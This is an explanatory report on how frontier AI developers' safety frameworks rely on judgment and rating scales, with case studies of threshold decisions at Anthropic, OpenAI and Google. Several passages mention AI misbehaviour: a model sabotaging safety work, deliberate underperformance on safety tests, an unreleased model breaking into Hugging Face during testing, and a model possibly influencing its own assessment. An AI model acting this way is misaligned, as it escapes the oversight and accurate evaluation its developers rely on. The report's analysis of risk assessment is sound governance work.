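# Reducing subjectivity and scoring artifacts in the risk assessments of frontier AI safety frameworks

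## What is being judged, and what can go wrong with a risk score?

A frontier AI safety framework is an AI developer's written plan for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. These plans most often cover help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and companies began to publish frameworks that September. Sixteen companies promised to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more later made the same promise. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of the frameworks, counted twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

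The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but SB 53, a 2025 California law, now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law leaves the design of risk management to the companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, and has government bodies check what the companies report. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches. So a developer's own opinion about how dangerous its model is matters well beyond the company.

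People assessing a frontier AI model have to decide whether it is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, and whether the risk left after those safeguards is small enough to accept. They make both decisions largely by judgment and often record the result as a word or a tier, such as "high" or "critical".

### One decision from start to finish

Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff begin with a threat scenario, such as a small group with modest resources using a model to help make a biological weapon. From the scenario they derive a capability threshold, the least ability a model would need to contribute to severe harm in that way. Staff can't measure this ability directly without letting someone build the weapon, so they run proxy evaluations, which test related knowledge and skills instead. They also set an alert level a little below the threshold to give warning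 before a model reaches it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, and guarding its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. Staff then test the safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is now acceptable. An internal governance body reads the safety case and decides whether to allow the release.

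No step in this sequence requires anyone to show that the probability of a disaster is below a stated number. Other industries do require this, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. AI frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative limit of this kind, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

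*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, explains why developers tie thresholds to a model's capabilities. The computing power used in training is easy to measure, but a small, efficient model may be dangerous and a large one harmless. Tying thresholds to risk itself, as aviation does, would be the most direct method, but no one can reliably estimate the risk from AI. Capability is a compromise between the two. However, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, a capability threshold mainly captures whether a harm is possible. It often leaves out circumstances that affect how probable the harm is, such as who is likely to attempt an attack.

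### The terms of risk assessment

The basic vocabulary of risk assessment is older than AI. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q9 (R1) on quality risk management* (2023), which drug makers and their regulators use, defines the main terms and borrows some of its definitions from international safety standards. A hazard is a potential source of harm. In medicine, harm means damage to health; AI frameworks also include harms such as large economic losses. Severity measures how bad the consequences could be. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so an assessor has to ask what might go wrong, how likely it is, and what would follow.

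Take a model that can guide a novice through growing a dangerous pathogen. The model's ability is the hazard, and the illness and deaths from an attack are the harm. Likelihood has to cover the whole chain in between: somebody must want to carry out the attack, get access to the model, get past its safeguards, and then succeed in a laboratory. A proxy evaluation bears on only part of that chain. (Risk managers use "likelihood" and "probability" as synonyms. Statisticians give "likelihood" a narrower meaning, which plays no part here.)

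Inherent risk is the risk before accounting for safeguards, and residual risk is what remains after them. Many AI developers also use marginal risk, the difference a model makes compared with some baseline. Uplift, a related term, is the extra ability a person gains from the model compared with the best alternative without it. The result depends on the baseline, and companies choose different ones, such as human performance, the company's previous model, or a competitor's model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a moving baseline can hide rising absolute risk, because every comparison looks reassuring if each release is only slightly riskier than the one before.

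### What a number on a scale means

Assessors record their views of likelihood and severity in different ways. Some write a probability, while others write "medium" or 3 out of 5. These formats differ in both precision and the arithmetic they permit. The standard account of these differences is *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), which sorts scales into four types.

| Scale | What the numbers convey | Example | What one may do with them |
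|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Numbers on football shirts | Count cases, find the commonest category |
| Ordinal | Order as well | Hardness of minerals; "low, medium, high" | Also take medians and percentiles |
| Interval | Equal differences as well | Temperature in Celsius; calendar dates | Also compare differences, take means and standard deviations |
| Ratio | Equal ratios as well, with a true zero | Length; number of deaths | Also say "twice as much", multiply and divide |

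The table is based on a simple test. Inches and centimetres are equally legitimate units of length, so a sound conclusion about length should not depend on which we use. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) describes Stevens's principle as using only statistics that remain valid when we switch from one legitimate set of numbers to another. The numbers on an ordinal scale represent only order, so any relabelling that keeps the order is legitimate.

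Changing the numbers assigned to rating categories can change which scenario has the higher average. Suppose three assessors rate the risk of two scenarios from 1 to 5. The first scenario gets 3, 3 and 3, for a mean of 3. The second gets 1, 2 and 5, for a mean of about 2.7, so the first looks worse. If the top category were labeled 8 instead of 5, the second scenario's mean would be about 3.7 and it would look worse, even though the assessors' judgments and the order of the categories are the same. The medians, 3 and 2, would not change.

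Multiplying ratings is no safer. A 2% chance of 1,000 deaths gives 20 expected deaths, but a likelihood rating of 2 times a severity rating of 3 gives 6, a number with no defined unit. This practice also occurs in AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework that multiplies its ratings into a hazard score between 1 and 64.

Stevens thought it improper in principle to average ordinal ratings, but he conceded that the averages often lead to useful results and saw little point in outlawing them. He wrote that they go wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal in size. Some statisticians reject his typology altogether as a guide to method. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complain that people who build it into statistical software ignore both the early criticisms and decades of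 progress in data analysis. That is a fair complaint against a blanket ban, but it is a weaker defence of a risk ranking that flips when somebody renames a category. The steps on a risk scale may also be very unequal. "Severe" might mean ten times the deaths of "serious", or a thousand times.

### Two faults that look alike

A risk rating can be wrong because of the people who gave it or the scale they used.

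Ruth and Tom, who work for an AI developer, each estimate the chance that someone will use a new model to disable a city's water supply within a year. They have the same test results and intelligence reports. The company rates a chance under 1% as low, 1% to 10% as medium, and over 10% as high. Ruth estimates 4%, which is medium, and Tom estimates 15%, which is high. The rating depends on who makes the assessment, which is what subjectivity means here.

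Subjective error has two parts. Bias is the average error, the amount by which assessors as a group are too high or too low. Noise is the scatter among them. In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, an interview with the psychologist who did much to popularise the distinction, the two fit together in one equation:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose we knew that the true chance was 8%. Ruth's estimate is then 4 percentage points too low and Tom's is 7 too high. Their average, 9.5%, is 1.5 points too high, which is the bias. Each estimate is 5.5 points from that average, which is the noise. The squared errors are 16 and 49, and their mean, 32.5, equals the squared bias plus the squared noise (1.5² + 5.5²).

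If Tom persuades Ruth and both write 15%, the noise disappears, but the bias is now 7 points and the mean squared error rises to 49. Agreement among assessors is worth having, but it is poor evidence that they are right, particularly if they work for the same employer and have read the same reports.

The other fault can appear even when the assessors agree and are correct. Suppose Ruth and Tom now put the water attack at 8%, a similar attack on a port at 2%, and one on a hospital network at 12%, and all three would do the same damage. The port and the water supply both get "medium", although the water attack is four times as likely. The hospital network gets "high", although an attack on it is only one and a half times as likely as one on the water supply. A manager who sees only the labels will treat the port and water risks as equal and the hospital risk as different in kind. This is a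 scoring artifact, a feature of the rating that comes from the scale, the arithmetic or the category boundaries rather than from the risk. One common form is range compression, in which risks of very different sizes get the same rating. More evidence or better training for Ruth and Tom would not fix this, so the company would have to redraw the bands or keep the percentages.

It is more useful to treat subjectivity and scoring artifacts separately, because they have different remedies and one can hide the other. Wide categories, for example, make assessors appear to agree more than they do. If Ruth had said 2% and Tom 8%, both would have written "medium", and an auditor comparing their forms would have found perfect consistency. The European Medicines Agency guideline instead counts badly designed scoring scales among the sources of subjectivity, which makes some sense because designing a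 scale involves judgment.

### Why judgment stays in

Scoring artifacts can in principle be removed, since people made the scale and can change it. Subjectivity is harder to reduce. Where the same kind of event has happened many times, assessors can check their estimates against how often it occurred. Aviation regulators, for example, have empirical data and failure modes that engineers understand well. For frontier AI, the Frontier Model Forum lists several obstacles, including a lack of historical data, the prospect of unprecedented failures, and the difficulty of modelling how people and institutions will respond.

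The gap varies by type of risk. Models have already exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and accessed databases without authorisation, so people who assess cyber risk are beginning to have events to study. There are no comparable events for a model escaping its developer's control on a catastrophic scale. Ziosi and colleagues suggest that cases like these may require asking experts for estimates through a structured procedure, though they add that researchers have barely examined how well this works for frontier AI. Test results do not close the gap, because a capability score is not a probability of harm. Two competent people can accept the same score and still disagree about how many groups would attempt an attack, and no count of past attacks will settle that disagreement.

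The missing record also limits which errors anyone can detect. A company can already measure noise by having several people rate the same scenario separately and comparing their answers. Measuring bias requires the true value, which nobody has for rare catastrophes. Even a perfect estimate would not settle how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on values as well as evidence.

Regulators and developers accept that some subjectivity will remain. The pharmaceutical guideline says it "cannot be completely eliminated" but that assessors can control it by addressing their biases and assumptions and making the most of relevant data. Google concedes that its own assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". A realistic aim is to narrow the spread of judgments where evidence allows and to record the differences that remain. If the file shows Ruth's 4% and Tom's 15%,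 with their reasons, an outsider can check and dispute their judgments, which isn't possible with a single "medium".

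## Where do AI developers' safety frameworks rely on judgment?

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a framework that sets out the steps from threat scenario to release decision, roughly as described above. The wording of these frameworks shows where staff have to use judgment and how much guidance they get.

Version 3.1 of Google's framework dates from April 2026, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect that July. OpenAI's position is less settled. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) came out in April 2025. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document because it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework to classify a new model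 as "Critical" for cyberattacks. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for the company's training practices as still in progress. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, covers safeguards during research, internal use and public release. It is organized by those stages, not by capability thresholds, so the 2025 text still appears to define OpenAI's thresholds.

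### Choosing the scenarios

A company tests for the harms it has decided to look for, and these three have decided differently.

| Risk | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Threshold | None | Under research |
| Cyberattacks | Threshold | None | Threshold |
| Manipulation of beliefs and behavior | Exploratory threshold | None | Outside the framework |
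| Automated AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Misaligned AI | Lower-tier threshold | Threshold | Under research |

(Misaligned AI means a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend, for instance by sabotaging their safety work.)

OpenAI gives the most explicit rules for drawing up such a list. It tracks a capability most closely if five criteria are met: staff can identify a plausible route from the capability to severe harm; they can build tests that closely follow the potential for that harm; the harm would be severe; nobody could cause it in the same way with the tools available in 2021; and it would be immediate or impossible to remedy. All five require judgment, and the requirement for a test means that a danger nobody yet knows how to measure can be left off the main list, however serious it is. OpenAI places several capabilities that fail the criteria,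 such as deliberately underperforming on safety tests, in a research group without High or Critical thresholds.

Developers disagree about whether their frameworks should track persuasion. OpenAI used to track it, but *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved it to the company's rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the reasoning unconvincing, arguing that society may have to deal with much of the problem but that this does not excuse the developer. Google has kept a threshold for harmful manipulation, but warns that research on it is at an early stage and that the threshold may change substantially. Test scores cannot settle this disagreement, because companies have to decide whether to assess a risk before they have any scores.

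The companies also differ on how bad a harm must be to count. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic describes catastrophic risk without figures, giving existential threats and the destabilization of global systems as examples, but for novel weapons it specifies consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Google gives no figure. This matters more since April 2026, when Google added a tier of "tracked" capability levels below its "critical" ones. Tracked levels concern "significant" harm and critical levels concern "severe" harm, and models at a critical level need a safety case. Staff therefore have to decide whether the harm in a scenario is significant or severe, although neither term is defined.

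### Wording the threshold

The three companies describe much the same concern about known biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's threshold applies to a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use these weapons. OpenAI's applies to a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance". Google's applies to a model that gives people with low to medium resources uplift that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale".

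None of the companies states how much a model must help someone to meet the threshold. Suppose trials somehow showed that 2% of novice teams could make a certain weapon with ordinary tools and 5% could do it with the model. The threshold would allow one assessor to call this gain small, because it is three percentage points, and another to call it significant, because successes are two and a half times as common.

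Google's phrase at least gives assessors a reason to ask how many teams will try, because expected harm depends on that number. The model in this example would add 0.3 expected successes if there were ten attempts in a decade, but only 0.03 if there were one. But Google doesn't specify how much additional expected harm crosses the threshold, so assessors can agree on every number and still disagree about whether the model crosses it.

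They also need a baseline to compare the model with. OpenAI's is the tools available in 2021, Google's is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's, for novel weapons, is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Unlike a moving baseline, a fixed one can't obscure rising risk, but it gets harder to apply each year. A company that recruits volunteers for a trial in 2026 has to imagine or recreate how they would have worked without tools they now use every day.

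A threshold can be much more specific without containing a measure of uplift. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs. A model crosses the threshold if it lets this team do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. This narrows the argument considerably because assessors know whose help the model has to replace, but they still have to judge whether the model can replace it.

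OpenAI's framework also requires judgment about whether a capability is High or Critical. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, while a Critical one creates a meaningful risk of a "qualitatively new" route. High capabilities require safeguards before release, and Critical ones require them during development too. Yet competent people can easily disagree about whether an attack is new in kind or an old one made faster and cheaper.

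### Thresholds with numbers in them

The companies have tried hardest to be exact about automated AI research. Anthropic counts its threshold as met if its models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It also counts the threshold as met if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or staff expect it to double, probably in part because of automated research.

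"Within a factor of five" is clearer than "competitive". But the condition concerns what the models would be able to do, and no company is likely to test that by replacing its entire research staff. Assessors must extrapolate from the tasks that models already perform, and decide whether the remaining human work, such as choosing which experiments to fund, is a small part of the job or the main part. Google's nearest equivalent requires that AI can replace any Google team working on AI capabilities at "approximately comparable" cost, which is stricter on cost but vaguer.

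The doubling condition looks more like a measurement. In Anthropic's example, developers normally scale up computing power threefold in a year and also make their algorithms three times as efficient, for an effective scale-up of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for an effective scale-up of 9 × 9 = 81.

Suppose Ruth and Tom apply this rule. They agree that the past year's effective scale-up was 100-fold, but Ruth puts the normal rate at 9-fold a year and Tom puts it at 12-fold. Because the rule squares the normal rate, this modest disagreement becomes a large one about the threshold, which is 81-fold for Ruth and 144-fold for Tom. Ruth therefore concludes that progress has doubled, while Tom concludes that it has not.

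Anthropic requires a doubling relative to both the rate its staff would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest rate they have observed without such contributions over at least three generations of models. Assessors have to estimate the expected rate because nobody can observe it. They must also find it "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff or computing power, which tend to grow at the same time.

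Anthropic has had to clarify this definition twice in 2026. In April, it explained that readers could take the original wording to mean either a doubling of progress or a doubling of researchers' productivity (Anthropic, 2026). These differ because twice the research effort may produce less than twice the progress. In July, the company addressed the case where progress would have fallen to half its usual pace without AI tools, but the tools kept it steady. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what would have happened, but progress has not accelerated. Anthropic decided that this does not cross the threshold, and remarked that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The company had already conceded in February that ruling out an earlier AI-research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

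OpenAI chose a different number for a similar danger. One sign of its Critical level is that a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for instance four weeks, at a pace sustainable for several months. A lasting threefold acceleration caused by AI would therefore meet Anthropic's condition but not this one, though the model responsible might still meet OpenAI's alternative sign, which is a research agent of superhuman ability. Neither company derives its multiple from an estimate of how much acceleration society could cope with, so the choice of number is also a judgment, though an unusually visible one.

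An assessor might still prefer precision to vagueness, with good reason. If Ruth and Tom disagree about the doubling, they can trace their disagreement to the figures 9 and 12 and look for better evidence, whereas they may never discover why they disagree about "significantly help".

### Choosing tests and setting the alarm

Developers using proxy evaluations must also decide which tests to run and how hard to try to get the model's best performance. Anthropic used to specify tests in advance. It stopped in October 2024, arguing that predefined tests might miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and began to require a case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Its current policy does not specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will be decisive. Staff can therefore use the best test available, but they can also choose it after they have some idea of how the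 model performs.

The effort testers put in can change a test's result. A model often does better if testers let it reason step by step, give it software tools, or keep the best of several attempts. Google promises "appropriate" amounts of such help. In a review of its framework's first year, Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques like these. It believed the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low. That may well be right, but it required a further judgment beyond the test results.

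In principle, an alarm level should be far enough below the threshold to cover the largest likely gain between two assessments, plus the error in the tests. If scores might rise by 10 points before the next assessment and the test is accurate to within 5 points, the alarm should be set 15 points below the threshold. But the threshold is defined in words such as "significantly help", so somebody first has to decide which result on a biology test corresponds to it.

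Anthropic's experience suggests that this is hard in practice. Its first policy called for a sixfold buffer in scale between a tested model and the threshold. The company later acknowledged that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence. It removed the number and asked for informal estimates. The correction was honest, since a figure that staff can't apply only gives the appearance of rigor, but it left staff to judge how large the margin should be.

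Google sets its alert thresholds using test results, expert assessments and other information, and it may change them in either direction. If progress speeds up, staff can set a threshold to trigger earlier. If a model reaches a threshold and staff judge that the risk remains acceptable and the critical level is still distant, the response plan may include updating the threshold. A threshold that triggers too often does need adjusting, but the staff who adjust it have just seen a result that would otherwise cause them work and delay, so it matters whether they write down their reasons before changing it.

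Developers also use judgment to decide whether a new version of a model gets a full assessment. Google requires one if the version has "meaningful" new capabilities or "material" improvements, and staff believe these could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk.

### Crediting safeguards

Once a model reaches a threshold, assessors must decide how much protection its safeguards provide. Google tests how often a model refuses dangerous requests and how well it withstands jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its training. Staff use the results to judge how likely attackers are to succeed. They also use what Google calls "expert-driven estimates" for quantities that the tests don't measure.

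Google recommends only moderate security for the weights of a model that crosses its cyber threshold, designed to stop insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It acknowledges that states might want such a model, but argues that automated cyber-defense and social adaptation could limit the damage from a theft, and that stronger security would hold back innovation too much. The recommended level therefore combines a judgment about the danger with a judgment about the lost innovation, and someone could accept the first but reject the second.

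Anthropic's safety policy used to list the controls that each level of danger required. Anthropic now considers such lists too rigid for future models and asks instead for a "strong argument" that people will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. It acknowledges that people may have very different ideas of a good argument. Since rewriting the policy in February 2026, Anthropic has also presented these standards as recommendations for the industry, which it can't promise to meet alone.

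Some safeguard goals are easier to check because an auditor could test them. Anthropic plans to improve its internal attack testing until its own testers are better at finding jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants combined. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity.

Even a measurable safeguard protects only the models that someone decides to apply it to. OpenAI's monitoring was not running on an unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. That misjudgment left the model without a safeguard that might have worked. OpenAI now requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models above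 a certain capability.

### Accepting what remains

Google accepts the remaining risk of misuse when staff assess that safeguards have brought it "to an acceptable level". This criterion is circular, so the decision depends on the four considerations Google lists: how well the safeguards work, how widely Google will release the model, what other public models can do, and how often related incidents have happened. Google doesn't assign weights to these, so two reviewers could agree about all four and still reach opposite decisions.

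Comparing a model with other models also brings back the moving baseline that Google's threshold avoids. Staff measure uplift against a world without generative AI when they decide whether a model is dangerous, but in deciding whether to release it, they may consider that a competitor already offers a similar model with weaker safeguards. The added risk may then be low, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest.

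Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally make the final decision. If a comparison with competitors plays a major part in the case for going ahead, Anthropic also requires approval from its board and from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, company leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them. Both companies' procedures specify who makes the decision without giving them a limit to apply.

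Developers often state their conclusions in words rather than numbers. One of the main claims in the August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" in the company's models. Four supporting claims rate related possibilities as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderately reassuring pieces of evidence can together be very reassuring, but only if they are reasonably independent. Suppose an assessor starts at a probability of 50%, and either of two pieces of evidence alone would lower it to 20%. If the two are independent, together they lower it to about 6%. If both rest on the same tests, it stays at 20%. Readers can't tell from the words alone which calculation, if any, the assessor had in mind.

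A developer can instead set a numerical cut-off, as xAI did in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. It would deploy a system only if the system answered fewer than 5% of restricted queries and was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Anyone with the test can check whether a model passes, but the limit applies only to the model's behavior on a chosen set of questions, so the risk itself can remain as uncertain as before. The company also had to judge which questions to include and what rate was safe. If each rephrasing of a request had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who made 14 attempts would have a slightly better than even chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%).

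### What the European Code asks for

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, sets some requirements for these criteria. It gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models. Companies that sign it must define measurable risk tiers for each of the main risks. The tiers must be based on model capabilities but can also include other factors, such as risk estimates, and at least one must be a tier that the model hasn't reached. Companies must also explain and justify how they use the tiers to decide whether risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin for uncertainty.

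The Code thus requires developers to have an acceptance criterion but lets them choose its level. They have to give reasons for their choice, which allows others to challenge it, but a regulator who disagrees has no official number to cite.

The Code requires companies to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, using methods that are at least state of the art, but it lets them choose the form of the estimate. They may express it as a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or in another adequate format, and it may be qualitative, quantitative or something in between. The Code's examples include a one-word score such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix that pairs "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a matrix with ranges of percentages and of damage in euros. A company may therefore report the same risk as a pair of adjectives or as a pair of numerical ranges.

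### Grading the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 assessment mentioned earlier, compared twelve frameworks with risk management in other safety-critical industries. It used 65 criteria, grouped into risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Overall scores ran from 8% to 35%. Every provider scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, or how much risk it is prepared to accept.

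These percentages are themselves judgments. The assessors chose the criteria, weighted them, and judged how far each text met them. A provider with 30% has not necessarily managed risk twice as well as one with 15%, and different weights could reorder providers with close scores. The assessors also graded published documents, so a company that works carefully but publishes little will score badly.

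The finding on risk tolerance is more reliable than the ranking. It doesn't depend on small differences between scores, and readers can confirm from the frameworks themselves that numerical limits on risk are largely missing.

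## How have developers decided whether a model crossed a threshold?

Developers announce these decisions in system cards, which accompany a new model and report its test results. Since February 2026, Anthropic has also published Risk Reports, which assess the risk from its models as a group. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organization GovAI, that no other frontier company explains in a structured way why it chose to go ahead. As a result, outsiders can reconstruct Anthropic's decisions in more detail than any other developer's.

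### Safeguards without a verdict

In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4 could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons. If so, the model needed the protections of ASL-3, the third of the company's AI Safety Levels. These include classifiers that screen conversations and block dangerous ones in real time, checks on users exempt from the screening, and stronger protection of the model's weights.

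Much of the evidence came from a trial that Anthropic summarized in its February 2026 Risk Report. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had the internet but no Claude models, and the other had a version of Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The internet group scored 25% and the Opus 4 group scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points. Anthropic had set its ASL-3 threshold at 2.8 times the internet group's score, and the Opus 4 group reached 2.53 times. All participants also ran into critical failures.

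Opus 4 therefore fell short of the mark, but Anthropic activated the protections anyway because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them. The margin of error helps explain this decision. The mark corresponds to a score of 70% (2.8 × 25%), and the range for Opus 4 was 50% to 76%, so the true result could have been on either side. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 42%, plus or minus 11 points. Its whole range was well below 70%, and Anthropic left it under the lighter ASL-2 protections.

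Under the "cannot rule out" rule, the safeguards followed if staff couldn't make the required case that a model was far enough from the threshold. Nobody had to prove that the model was dangerous. The rule makes sense when a false alarm costs money and blocks some harmless questions, while a miss could kill many people. But it also means that activating ASL-3 for Opus 4 shows that staff were unsure about the model, and is little evidence of how dangerous it was.

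The 2.8 mark is a ratio of rubric scores, but a plan that scores 63% is not necessarily 2.53 times as likely to work as one that scores 25%. The ratio also depends on how well people score without the model. If better search tools had raised the internet group's score to 40%, no model could have reached 2.8, because a perfect score would be only 2.5 times as high.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It classified the system as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in 2026 OpenAI was similarly unable to rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a much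 more capable model.

Google DeepMind's alert levels let it act before it has to decide whether a model has reached a critical level. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert level for help with cyberattacks, but the company judged that it had not reached the critical level. The company thought a later version might do so within months, so it sped up its work on safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, were responding to doubt about what a model could already do.

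### Sixteen colleagues and a saturated test

By early 2026 Anthropic was finding it harder to decide whether Claude could do AI research by itself. Its threshold at the time was the ability to do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher working remotely. If a model crossed it, the company had to describe the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level.

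Anthropic had designed its tests to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. A model that fails at short research tasks can hardly do a researcher's whole job, so a low score is enough to do this. Once models improve enough to score well, the tests can no longer show whether they have crossed the threshold, because a model may do well at short tasks and still be unable to run a project for a month.

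Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, scored 0.613 on one set of research tasks. Anthropic would have ruled out that the model had crossed the threshold if it had scored below 0.6, a cutoff based on the test designer's judgment. On most tasks in another set, the model scored at or near the maximum. Researchers call this saturation, which means the test can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. In another test, the model performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold (software that gives a model tools and organizes its work) as with the standard one.

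According to the model's system card, specialist teams at Anthropic summarized the evidence in a report, a separate team criticized it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final determination. Because the benchmarks could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, they relied mainly on qualitative impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees.

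Anthropic reported that none of the 16 survey respondents thought better scaffolding and tools had more than a 50% chance of turning the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. They said that the model could not manage an ambiguous task for a week and did not know enough about the organization to set priorities. Their estimates of how much more productive it made them ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

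METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives more details of the survey. Five of the 16 respondents at first chose an answer other than the lowest one, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. According to METR, an accurate summary would be that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and the other, one of those five, never directly answered the question as intended.

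Following up was reasonable if people had misread the question, but Anthropic followed up only with those whose answers implied more risk. It could therefore correct mistaken answers that overstated the risk but not ones that understated it. METR had no reason to think that the staff who followed up put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

The wording may also have influenced the answers. The survey opened with a statement to employees that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the next safety level in or out, and the crucial question appeared under a label about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered these to be minor problems. It was more concerned about the answer options, because "below 50%" covers everything from impossible to nearly even odds. An employee who thinks the chance is 45% ticks the same box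 as one who thinks it is 1%. Sixteen estimates of 1% would be good evidence that the threshold is far away, while sixteen estimates of 45% would be a reason to prepare for it, but both would produce the same survey results.

Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, though it repeated an earlier warning that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult". It also ruled out a higher threshold for biological and other weapons. In an expert trial, Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than its predecessor and made errors that produced unworkable protocols. But Anthropic said the result was less clear than it would have liked and that it had a limited understanding of who might attempt an attack.

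In February 2026 Anthropic admitted to substantial uncertainty but still declared the thresholds uncrossed, whereas in May 2025 uncertainty had been enough to activate safeguards. As a precaution, it published a report on the risk of sabotage for Claude Opus 4.6. When it released its previous large model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, it had promised to write such a report for every more capable frontier model, to the standard that the AI-research threshold would require. Anthropic thus did much of what it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold, without having to decide whether it had.

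Staff had also used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested it and to analyze the results, because they were short of time. Anthropic thought the risk from this was small but acknowledged that a misaligned model could in principle influence its own assessment.

### Why Anthropic changed the rules

Two weeks after publishing the sabotage report, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Its main argument was that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic dropped its commitment to reach an acceptable level of risk regardless of what its competitors did.

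Its other reason was that the thresholds had proved ambiguous, and the old policy attached severe consequences to crossing them, including very costly safeguards or even a pause in development. Williams and Freund explain that this gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one, which could mislead the public about the risk.

The incentive can affect even honest people, because how sure they want to be before declaring that a model has crossed a threshold can depend on what happens next. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 40% chance that a model has crossed. If crossing means switching on classifiers that the company has already built, she can recommend them as a precaution. If it means stopping work while competitors continue, she will want to be much surer before she declares a crossing, and a saturated test will always leave her some doubt.

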